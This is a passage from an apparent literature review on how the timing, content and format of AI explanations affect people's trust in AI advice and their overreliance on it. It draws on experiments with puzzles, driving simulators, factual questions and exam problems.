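| No | Answer-first | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| No | No AI | 66% | 86 | – |
| Yes | Immediate | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Yes | Answer-first | 76% | 55 | 44% |
| Yes | No AI | 51% | 44 | – |

Without timers, the order made no significant difference to accuracy, speed or overreliance. With timers, people were faster with immediate display than with answer-first display but followed more bad advice, and their accuracy was about the same.

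Which order is better under time pressure therefore depends on what the work requires. At these average speeds, someone with timers would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes with immediate display and earn roughly 22 points, compared with about 22 puzzles and roughly 17 points with answer-first display. Immediate display is better if every untreated patient counts as a failure. But if a wrong treatment does more harm than a delay, the extra mistakes among the seven additional patients might cancel the benefit.

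In short decisions, delayed advice can also come too late to use. Swaroop and colleagues discuss a 2023 study by Cao and colleagues in which giving people less time to reconsider after seeing an AI's advice usually made them rely on it less. Similarly, many people in the late group of the essay task barely used the chatbot when they had only 10 minutes.

A deadline may affect how people work even after it is removed. In another experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. After working under a timer, they kept working quickly in the blocks without one. With immediate display, timers did not significantly increase how often people followed bad advice.

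The best order may also depend on the person. People who followed a lot of bad advice in the first half of the main experiment tended to do so in the second half too. Swaroop and colleagues looked at how a group that received a random mix of displays did on hard puzzles under time pressure. The half of this group who relied most on bad advice scored 55% with immediate display and 70% when they answered first. The other half were about equally accurate either way, and faster with immediate display.

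A system could use this pattern to ask for a first answer only from people who tend to copy bad advice, and only on hard cases. But the comparison was exploratory, with only about 23 people in each half. Need for cognition and standard personality traits did not significantly predict who would overrely, so the system would have to track how each person used its advice before it could adapt.

Changing the display from case to case could also affect how people respond to it. Without timers, people in the mixed group followed bad immediate advice more often than people who saw immediate advice on every puzzle. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect, meaning that people rely more on help they get only some of the time, but they did not find it under time pressure. An adaptive system would therefore need testing as a whole, since people may use each display differently when they don't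 know which one is coming.

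## Explaining before or after the system acts

The experiments so far timed explanations relative to the person's answer, but other researchers time them relative to the system's action. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) formally distinguishes explanations that come before, during and after the event they explain. If an AI reads an X-ray and then explains its reading to a clinician who hasn't answered yet, the explanation comes after the AI's action but before the clinician's answer. Studies that time explanations by the system's action mostly measure trust and satisfaction, often because the person has no answer to give.

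### Telling people about bias in advance

In *When to Explain?*, Chen, Liao and Sundar (2024) varied when 303 people received an explanation of an AI system (before, after or both) and whether the system's performance was biased. They measured how well people thought their trust matched the system, how well they understood it and how satisfied they were with using it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes the explanations given beforehand as a way of informing users about a system's biases, which would make them closer to a general warning than to the reasons for a particular answer.

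Explaining before the AI acted seemed most valuable when the AI was biased, while explaining afterward seemed better when it wasn't. People who received both explanations tended to report better-calibrated trust whether or not the AI was biased, although the repetition was a concern. The researchers word all three findings tentatively. With three timings and two kinds of AI performance, the study had at least six combinations. If each participant saw only one, each combination had about 50 people or fewer.

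Expectations may explain the pattern. People warned that a system makes more mistakes about some groups can make sense of those mistakes when they appear. If the system performs well, the warning only gives them a reason to doubt it. Penn State reports that in a related dating-site study by some of the same researchers, users needed a more detailed explanation when the system underdelivered.

People's trust can also depend more on what they see a system do than on what they know about it. In an earlier experiment with 430 people, Chen and Sundar (2023) found that people considered well-labelled training data more credible and so trusted the AI more, but not when the AI's predictions showed racial bias.

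Designers can't easily turn the 2024 result into a rule, because the better timing depends on whether the AI will be biased, which they often don't know. Explaining both before and after the system acts means they don't have to guess, but it gives people more to read.

Perceived calibration also differs from actual calibration, which means trusting a system as much as its reliability warrants. Someone can be sure she knows when to trust an AI and still accept most of its wrong answers.

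### A car that announces its next move

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, tested the timing of explanations with 32 people in a driving simulator. The simulated car drove itself, and participants could not take over. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes. On each drive, the car took three unexpected but reasonable actions, such as changing lanes or stopping for a police vehicle.

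On one drive, the car gave no explanations. On another, it spoke seven seconds before each action ("Rerouting, traffic reported ahead."). On a third, it spoke within a second after acting ("Roadway obstruction, changed lanes."). On the fourth, it explained what it planned to do and, seven seconds later, asked the driver to approve. If the driver refused, the car did not act.

| Measure | Result |
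|---|---|
| Trust, rated from 1 to 7 | Higher when the car explained first than when it said nothing (p = .013), explained afterwards (p = .018) or asked permission (p = .04) |
| Trust, drives ranked from 1 to 4 | Explaining first and asking permission both ranked above the other two |
| Preference (how well words such as "intelligent" and "helpful" fitted the car) | Higher when the car explained first than when it said nothing (p = .013) or asked permission (p = .031) |
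| Anxiety | No significant difference (p = .67) |
| Mental workload | No significant difference (p = .09) |

Averaged across the two drives with explanations but no request for permission, trust was no higher than in the silent drive (p = .48). This may surprise people, since 27 of the 30 surveyed for *What's Happening* (2025) believed they would trust an automated car significantly more if it could explain its actions. In the simulator, only explanations given before the car acted increased trust.

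Du and colleagues' results don't establish their other conclusion, that people preferred the car that explained first to the one that explained afterwards. The significant differences they report in preference are between the car that explained first and two others, the silent car and the car that asked permission.

Anxiety and workload could not have fallen much, since anxiety averaged 2.6 on a seven-point scale and workload averaged 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 20. The researchers had told participants that the car could drive safely on its own, and nobody was in real danger.

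The trust result has a more serious problem, because each kind of drive had different events. The car that explained first slowed behind an oversized vehicle, rerouted around traffic and stopped for a police vehicle. The car that explained afterwards changed lanes twice, once for a truck that had stopped abruptly, and rerouted around a hazard. A sudden lane change may lower trust whatever explanation the car gives. Rotating the events among the drives would have ruled this out.

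The advance messages also gave both a reason and an announcement of the action, as in "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." The announcement alone might stop people from being startled. A drive with announcements but no reasons would have shown whether the reasons added anything.

Earlier driving studies fit the idea that explanations should come first. Du and colleagues describe three studies in which explanations given before the car acted had benefits such as greater trust or a stronger preference for the car. In a fourth study, by Körber and colleagues (2018), the explanation came after the car asked the driver to take over. Trust did not rise significantly, although people felt they understood the system better. Because these studies differed in more than timing, Du and colleagues compared the timings directly.

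It is less clear how much notice people need. In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues describe a game in which 17 players collected coins of a colour named in a brief cue. Players took an average of 2.58 seconds to act on the cue, close to the three seconds that the researchers' model of attention had predicted. But slower players would need more time than the average, and a spoken explanation, such as a sentence about an emergency vehicle, takes longer to hear and understand than the brief instruction used in the game.

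### When waiting did not reduce trust

A newer experiment found no loss of trust when a car waited before speaking. Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When2Talk*, put 41 people in the passenger seat of a self-driving car in virtual reality. One version of the car played a short message at the start of every event. The other spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, following a fixed plan that accounted for the event's importance and what the passenger was doing. When both versions spoke, they used the same recording.

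The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7, first for the car that always spoke at once and then for the selective car.

| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective car | Interruption | Trust | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Spoke at once | 1.90 → 2.46 | 5.88 → 5.56 | 5.88 → 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Waited | 4.02 → 2.56 | 4.44 → 4.88 | 3.98 → 4.22 |
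| Blocked drop-off point | Video on phone | Waited | 4.34 → 2.51 | 4.73 → 5.00 | 5.10 → 4.78 |
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Stayed silent | 3.68 → 1.49 | 5.29 → 4.63 | 4.71 → 2.39 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Stayed silent | 3.90 → 1.63 | 5.05 → 4.71 | 3.85 → 2.51 |
| Mild slowdown | Video on phone | Stayed silent | 4.39 → 2.20 | 4.29 → 4.98 | 3.56 → 2.44 |

A delayed message was tested in only two events, the later arrival time and the blocked drop-off point. In both, people found the message less interrupting and more appropriate when it was delayed, while its usefulness and their trust did not change significantly. Silence also reduced interruption, but people found it less useful than a message. Overall satisfaction was slightly higher with the selective car (5.17 against 4.71), but the difference was not significant.

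These results are consistent with those of Du and colleagues, because neither of the newer cars gave an explanation before an event began. They are also evidence against the idea that trust keeps falling the longer an explanation is delayed. A passenger watching a video loses little if she hears 20 seconds later that the drop-off point is blocked, but an unexplained lane change may alarm her at once.

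Average trust was almost identical for the two cars (4.95 and 4.96), but the more people had trusted automated vehicles beforehand, the more they trusted the selective car relative to the other one (r = .72). By a rough calculation from the published figures, someone whose initial trust was about 4.9 out of 7 would rate the selective car about 1.1 points higher than the other car, while someone who started at about 2.1 would rate it about 1.1 points lower.

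The link was strongest when the selective car gave no message. Some passengers wanted a message to show that the system had detected an event. One said that hearing about the emergency vehicle "confirms that the car noticed the event too". Passengers watching the road also had a larger pupil response when the car gave no message. Pupils can widen with effort or alertness, so the silence may have made people watch more closely or feel uneasy.

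For the emergency vehicle, both cars played the same message at the same moment, yet people found it more interrupting from the selective car (p = .036). A message may stand out more from a car that is usually quiet. Whatever the cause, ratings of an explanation can differ by half a point even when its content and timing are the same.

People don't always prefer selective explanations. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations on very small devices and found that participants preferred always-on explanations to adaptive ones. The adaptive system was inefficient, so better timing might have changed their minds. Text on a small screen is also easier to ignore than a voice.

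### Trust without a decision

None of these experiments measured whether timing helps people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. The nutrition experiment suggests that ratings are a poor substitute for that measure, because participants found the forcing designs more complex even though those designs reduced overreliance.

*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) proposes that people value explanations for their instrumental, hedonic and cognitive utility. Roughly, an explanation can help people act, feel better or understand. A passenger who can't take control has little use for help in acting, but an explanation may still comfort her or help her understand.

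More trust can improve or worsen decisions, depending on how often the system is right. If explaining first makes a person more likely to accept the AI's advice, by the same amount whether it is right or wrong, her decisions improve when the AI is usually right and get worse when it is usually wrong.

A good explanation of a biased system may need to lower trust in it. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2026) found that when people looked at visual explanations of biased models, better understanding was associated with lower trust. Using higher trust as the measure of success would have ranked those explanations in the wrong order.

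One earlier driving study did measure behaviour. According to Du and colleagues, Koo and colleagues (2015) compared messages that explained why a car was acting, how it was acting, or both. People felt most positive when they heard only why, but they drove most safely when they heard both, so the explanation people like most may not be the one that helps them most. The study can't show which timing is best, because all the messages came before the action.

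In Du and colleagues' experiment, the drive on which the car asked permission came closest to testing drivers' judgement. Drivers heard the car's reasons, had seven seconds to consider them and could refuse. But the car proposed only reasonable actions, so a driver who approved everything would have made no mistakes. The researchers also analysed drivers' attitudes rather than their approvals. Participants considered this car less intelligent than the one that explained before acting (p = .041). Designers who relied on such ratings might remove the only chance a driver has to stop a mistake.

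To test drivers' judgement, researchers would need a car that sometimes proposes a bad action, such as pulling over for a siren on another road. Some drivers would hear only the proposed action before deciding, and others would also hear the reason. The researchers could count how often each group refused good and bad proposals. An explanation after the action couldn't affect that decision, but it might improve later ones, so testing its effect would require giving drivers similar proposals again.

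The same distinction matters for AI agents, which carry out a series of actions for a user. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* lists several points at which an agent could explain itself, including during planning, after planning but before acting, after every action and at the end. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* treats the right moment as an open question. An explanation before an action lets the user stop it, if the agent waits for an answer. An explanation after the action can help her contest it, reverse it if still possible, or learn how to work with the agent next time.

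## Rationale content compared with timing

Most of the experiments so far varied the timing of an AI's reasons and kept the reasons the same. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, varied the content and kept the timing the same. Their 308 participants saw every AI answer immediately, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Explanations led people to accept more answers, right or wrong, while sources led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People also rejected wrong answers more often when the explanation contradicted itself.

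### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues chose what to test after watching 16 people use ChatGPT. In 11 cases, a participant reached the right answer even though ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those the participant had checked a source.

In the main experiment, each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional language model called Theta answered four of them correctly and four incorrectly, and participants got no feedback. The researchers generated Theta's explanations in advance by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The sources for each question were three real web pages that participants could open.

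| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Gap (right minus wrong, in points) | −11.0 | −4.6 | +5.2 | +3.0 |
| Correct final answers | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

When people saw only the AI's answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. On these questions, the wrong answer often sounded more likely.

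Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers from the AI. Without sources, they raised acceptance by 11 percentage points for right answers and 4.6 for wrong ones, so overall accuracy rose by about 3 points. When sources were already shown, explanations raised acceptance by 6.5 points for right answers and 8.7 for wrong ones. At those rates, adding an explanation would improve accuracy only if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time. Many real systems are right more often than that, so an explanation can increase overreliance and still lead to more correct decisions.

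Sources helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, 24.2% if they didn't, and 19.5% when there were no sources. Participants chose whether to click through to a source, which makes these figures hard to interpret. It also means the study tested on-demand evidence as well as content.

The contradictions were accidental and appeared in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers. For the Brazil question, Theta answered yes, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, a share of about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one (p = .002).

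The contradictions occurred in only three questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves. Contradictory explanations also did little better than no explanation, and people accepted about 73% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation. The explanations date from mid-2024, and newer models may contradict themselves less often. Their remaining wrong answers would then be less likely to come with this useful warning.

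### Four meanings of quality

A better rationale can be one that is more correct, meaning that its statements are true and support its conclusion. It can also be one that is more faithful to the model, meaning that it describes how the model actually reached its answer, or one that is easier to check. Or it can be one that helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, so that the gap between how often they accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice is wider than it would be without the rationale.

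A rationale can be faithful, correct or helpful without being all three. Suppose an AI calls a wrist broken because of a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays. A rationale that names the label is faithful and would help a clinician reject the advice. If it instead describes a real gap in the bone, it is correct but unfaithful. Theta's explanation about Brazil was a bad argument for its answer, but it helped people see that the answer was wrong.

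The gaps in the table measure how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Explanations widened the gap by 6.4 points and sources by 16.2. Sources probably helped more because they gave people facts from outside the AI's own argument. This is consistent with an earlier question-answering study by Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in which explanations that supplied background information reduced overreliance, while highlighting parts of the text did not affect it. But the background information also made people more confident in their judgements, including the wrong ones.

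Evidence on faithfulness is harder to find. Kim and colleagues did not claim that Theta's explanations described how a model had reached its answer. A 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues compared faithful and unfaithful explanations, and when each participant saw only one kind, people trusted the two kinds equally. This is unsurprising, because readers usually can't tell from an explanation whether it is faithful.

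People's ratings are also an unreliable measure of an explanation's quality. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), participants used good, medium or bad explanations to navigate maps. They rated the better explanations as more helpful, but the explanations shortened their routes more on some maps than on others.

### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation that language models produce. They gave high school graduates eight problems each in maths, physics and chemistry from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. They judged whether the answer from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was correct, and earned 25 cents for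 each correct judgement. The model was right on four of the eight problems.

Participants were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the model's answer. The other four also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. Participants who said they immediately knew a problem's solution had to give it before seeing the model's answer, but otherwise the answer and any explanation appeared together.

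| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, or that reasoning traces made people accept answers whether or not they were correct. The full trace led to the same accuracy as the two-sided explanation and a slightly wider gap. People who saw the trace accepted wrong answers no more often than people who saw no explanation.

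"False trust" here means the share of answers people judged correct that were actually wrong. It was highest with no explanation (47.3%), lower with every kind of explanation, and lowest with the two-sided explanation (40.9%).

The two-sided explanation led people to accept the fewest wrong answers, so it may be the best choice if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. But the experiment is too small to rank the explanations, because each percentage for right or wrong answers is based on only about 100 judgements, and differences of 7 points between groups could easily be due to chance.

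In 43.5% of cases, the study's participants said the trace did not help them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They accepted only 35.6% of the answers in those cases and judged 66.7% correctly. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% and judged 55.8% correctly. A trace that digresses or backtracks may be a sign to readers that the model is having difficulty, as the contradictions about Brazil were. If so, polished summaries like those in the hiring experiment could remove that sign.

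People found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding the AI's reasoning in 83.0% of cases, although a different model had written it after the answer was finished. They were apparently rating the argument's clarity, since it could not show how the first model had reached its answer.

### Partial explanations and graphs

Designers can also change how much of a rationale people see. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations reduced overreliance, but full explanations reduced it more. The partial explanations may have left out what people needed to check the AI's suggestion. In the mazes, explanations were useful because they made checking easier.

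Partial explanations might still do more for people's skills in the long run. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested such methods in single sessions.

*GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) varied the form of a rationale while keeping its argument the same. For each of 15 puzzles, 204 participants gave a first answer, saw a language model's rationale and then gave a final answer. The model made no recommendation beyond the conclusion of its rationale. One group read the rationale as text with headings and bullet points. Another saw it as a diagram, with short labels for the steps and coloured lines between them to show support and objection. On five of the puzzles, the rationale supported a wrong answer.

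Some participants solved verbal puzzles, such as working out from a timetable when someone could have gone to the park. Others solved visual puzzles by completing a pattern of shapes. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of seeing a diagram instead of text. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the paper's interaction estimates.

| | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
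| Wrong rationale followed | −14.4 | about +11 |
| Right rationale rejected | about +3 | +18.6 |
| Right rationale accepted or wrong one rejected | about +3 | −16.5 |

Diagrams reduced overreliance on the AI when the puzzles were verbal, and the benefit came from the hard puzzles. A diagram shows each step of a verbal argument, so a reader can look for the one that fails. With visual puzzles, participants had to translate abstract labels back into shapes, which probably made checking harder. They asked for the explanation to be drawn on the picture itself.

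The improvement on verbal puzzles came almost entirely from better handling of wrong rationales, so its value depends on how often the AI errs. According to the break-even formula, diagrams would improve accuracy when the AI is right less than about 85% of the time. The true threshold could be quite different because the estimate for right rationales is imprecise.

People found text more satisfying than diagrams for verbal puzzles and diagrams more satisfying for visual ones, but in both cases the less satisfying format helped them more. A designer who relied on user ratings would have chosen the less helpful format for both kinds of puzzle.

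Everyone in this experiment answered first, so the timing of the rationale was the same in all groups. But the diagram hid some details until a person expanded a branch or moved the cursor over a label. It therefore changed the form of the rationale and also made a small part of it on-demand, so their effects can't be separated.

### Evidence without a recommendation

A more radical change is to leave out the recommendation. Tim Miller proposed this in 2023 in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*. He argued that people using an ordinary AI adviser must judge both the case and the advice. In his alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, the person considers a hypothesis and the system presents evidence for and against it.

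A clinician looking at the wrist X-ray might ask about a fracture. The system would show the gap in the bone's outline as evidence for one, and perhaps smooth edges around the gap as evidence against. She could then ask about an old, healed injury and compare the evidence for the two diagnoses, but the system would not recommend either.

Without a recommendation, people have nothing to accept or reject, though they could still give too much weight to the evidence the system selects. The proposal changes timing as well as content, because the person decides which hypothesis to explore and when.

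Benk and Miller's *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) analyzes data from 290 people who judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, which included misleading clues. The simulated AI, based on outputs from GPT-4, was right 70% of the time. Each participant did ten puzzles with feedback and ten without.

The researchers wanted to know what kinds of mistakes people made as well as how many. They used signal detection theory, which separates two aspects of a judgement. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well someone distinguishes puzzles that contain the theme from puzzles that don't. The decision criterion, written c, is how much evidence she needs before she answers that the theme is present. If H is the share of real themes she detects and F is the share of false themes she accepts, then

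d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)].

Z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The following two people are equally sensitive, but one has a stricter criterion:

| | Real themes detected | False themes accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 69% | 12% | 1.7 | 0.34 |
| More lenient | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 |

If half the puzzles contained the theme, the two people would have nearly the same accuracy, 78.5% and 80%, but the lenient one would report the theme when it was absent much more often. The researchers compare these errors to false accusations in forensic work.

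Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between Benk and Miller's groups, but the criterion did:

| What people saw | Criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | 0.19 lower |
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 lower |
| Recommendation and evidence to explore | 0.21 lower |
| Evidence to explore, no recommendation | 0.09 lower (not significant) |

People who saw a recommendation with an explanation therefore needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present. The shift was about as large as the difference between the two people in the example. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, because measuring accuracy alone would not reveal it. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge didn't affect their criterion.

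It is less clear whether the shift is harmful. The estimated criterion for people without AI was 1.16, which is very strict. The recommendations moved people towards 0, which would be the best criterion if themes were present about half the time and both kinds of mistake were equally bad. A lower criterion means that people answered "present" more often, but it doesn't show whether they followed the AI more often when it was wrong, so it doesn't measure overreliance.

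The advantage of removing the recommendation is uncertain too. The best test compares the two groups who could explore the evidence, since only one of them saw a recommendation. Their criteria differed by 0.12, about twice the standard error of 0.06 that the paper gives for most comparisons with the control group. Leaving out the recommendation therefore probably helped people keep their own standard of evidence, but it made decisions slower, with an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle with evidence alone and 28.9 seconds with a recommendation alone.

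### Varying timing and quality together

Comparing timing with quality would require varying both in the same experiment, which no published study appears to have done. The closest, *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), varied timing and the presence of an explanation. The researchers reused their student task, in which the AI is correct for 11 of 15 students. Of the 298 people analysed, roughly half saw the AI's prediction at once and half gave their own answer before seeing it. In each half, about half the people also saw the three factors that best supported the prediction.

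Answering first increased overreliance, and explanations had no significant effect on it. The odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high when people answered first (p = .001), assuming the usual coding of the statistical model. Someone who accepted half of the wrong predictions with immediate display would accept about 61% after answering first. This contradicts Buçinca and colleagues' result for forcing in the nutrition experiment but agrees with the face-matching experiment in which advice appeared only after a disagreement.

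Spillner and colleagues think people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's assessment of it. There were only four wrong predictions, so the result could also depend on those four students.

This result does not show that timing matters more than quality, because the explanations were weak. A set of rules picked the factors that best fitted the AI's prediction, even when the prediction was wrong, so the explanation always supported the answer and could not expose a flaw. The timing change also moved the recommendation along with the explanation, so the experiment compared the effect of when all the advice appeared with the effect of including a poor rationale.

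The two factors did interact in their effect on trust, which participants rated from 1 to 5. Explanations raised average trust from 3.20 to 3.34 among people who answered first, but lowered it from 3.25 to 3.09 among people who saw the prediction immediately. So an explanation that looks helpful in a study with one timing may not look helpful with another.

In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), people saw an AI's answer, then its explanation, and then a rating of the explanation's quality. They became more accurate at each stage, but they had also spent longer on the case by then, and they could earn a bonus only in the last stage. Because everyone saw the information in the same order, the study can't show whether the quality rating would have helped more if it had come earlier.

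### Why separate experiments can't settle it

Without a combined experiment, it is tempting to compare the sizes of effects from different studies. In the nutrition experiment, forcing cut copying of the AI's wrong ingredient by 16 points. Sources cut acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and diagrams cut it by 14.4 points on Wang and colleagues' verbal puzzles. These figures might suggest that timing and content matter about equally, but the experiments differ in too many ways:

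| Study | What changed | Quality mainly affected | When the rationale appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation and sources | Ease of checking, through sources | Immediately, with source pages on demand |
| Palod and colleagues | Type of explanation | Several at once, including the balance of the argument | With the answer |
| *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* | Amount of explanation | Ease of checking | With the suggestion |
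| Wang and colleagues | Diagram or text | Ease of checking | After a first answer |
| Benk and Miller | Recommendation, explanation or evidence | None varied separately | During the decision |

None of these studies varied correctness or faithfulness while keeping everything else the same. All of them can show whether a rationale separates right answers from wrong ones, but that separation results from the other changes.

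The same percentage also means different things in different tasks. Rejecting one of Theta's wrong answers left only the right one, while people who rejected a wrong answer in the nutrition experiment still had about nine ingredients to choose from. The starting rates differed too. People accepted 78.2% of Theta's wrong answers when no explanation was shown, which left more room for improvement than there would be with a system whose mistakes people usually notice.

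Converting the results to standardised effect sizes wouldn't solve the problem. They divide a difference by the standard deviation of individual scores, and scores vary more when each person sees fewer wrong answers. Suppose that people accept about half of wrong answers on average, that their true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, and that a new design lowers everyone's rate by 10 points. The same 10-point drop would give a standardised effect of about 0.3 with three wrong answers per person and almost 0.6 with 30.

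Changes in timing and content also have no common unit, so a 30-second wait can't be matched to a given increase in a rationale's correctness. Researchers can make the effect of content look large by comparing an excellent rationale with a useless one, or small by comparing two that are nearly the same. The effect of timing likewise depends on whether the delay gives people enough time to think.

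A combined experiment could at least show whether timing matters less when the rationale is good. These invented figures show how often people might accept wrong advice:

| | Rationale shown immediately | Rationale shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to check | 60% | 50% |
| Easy to check | 35% | 33% |

Here, delaying the rationale reduces overreliance by 10 points when the rationale is hard to check but by only 2 when it is easy. The average effect, 6 points, would describe neither case. A designer whose rationale was already easy to check would gain little from delaying it.

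To isolate the effect of the rationale's timing, a study would have to show everyone the recommendation at the same point. For example, all participants could see the case and the recommendation, then record an answer. One group would see the rationale from the start, and the other only after recording that answer. Both groups could then revise their answers. Each group would need both right and wrong recommendations, because a rationale that makes people reject all advice would look excellent if the AI were always wrong.
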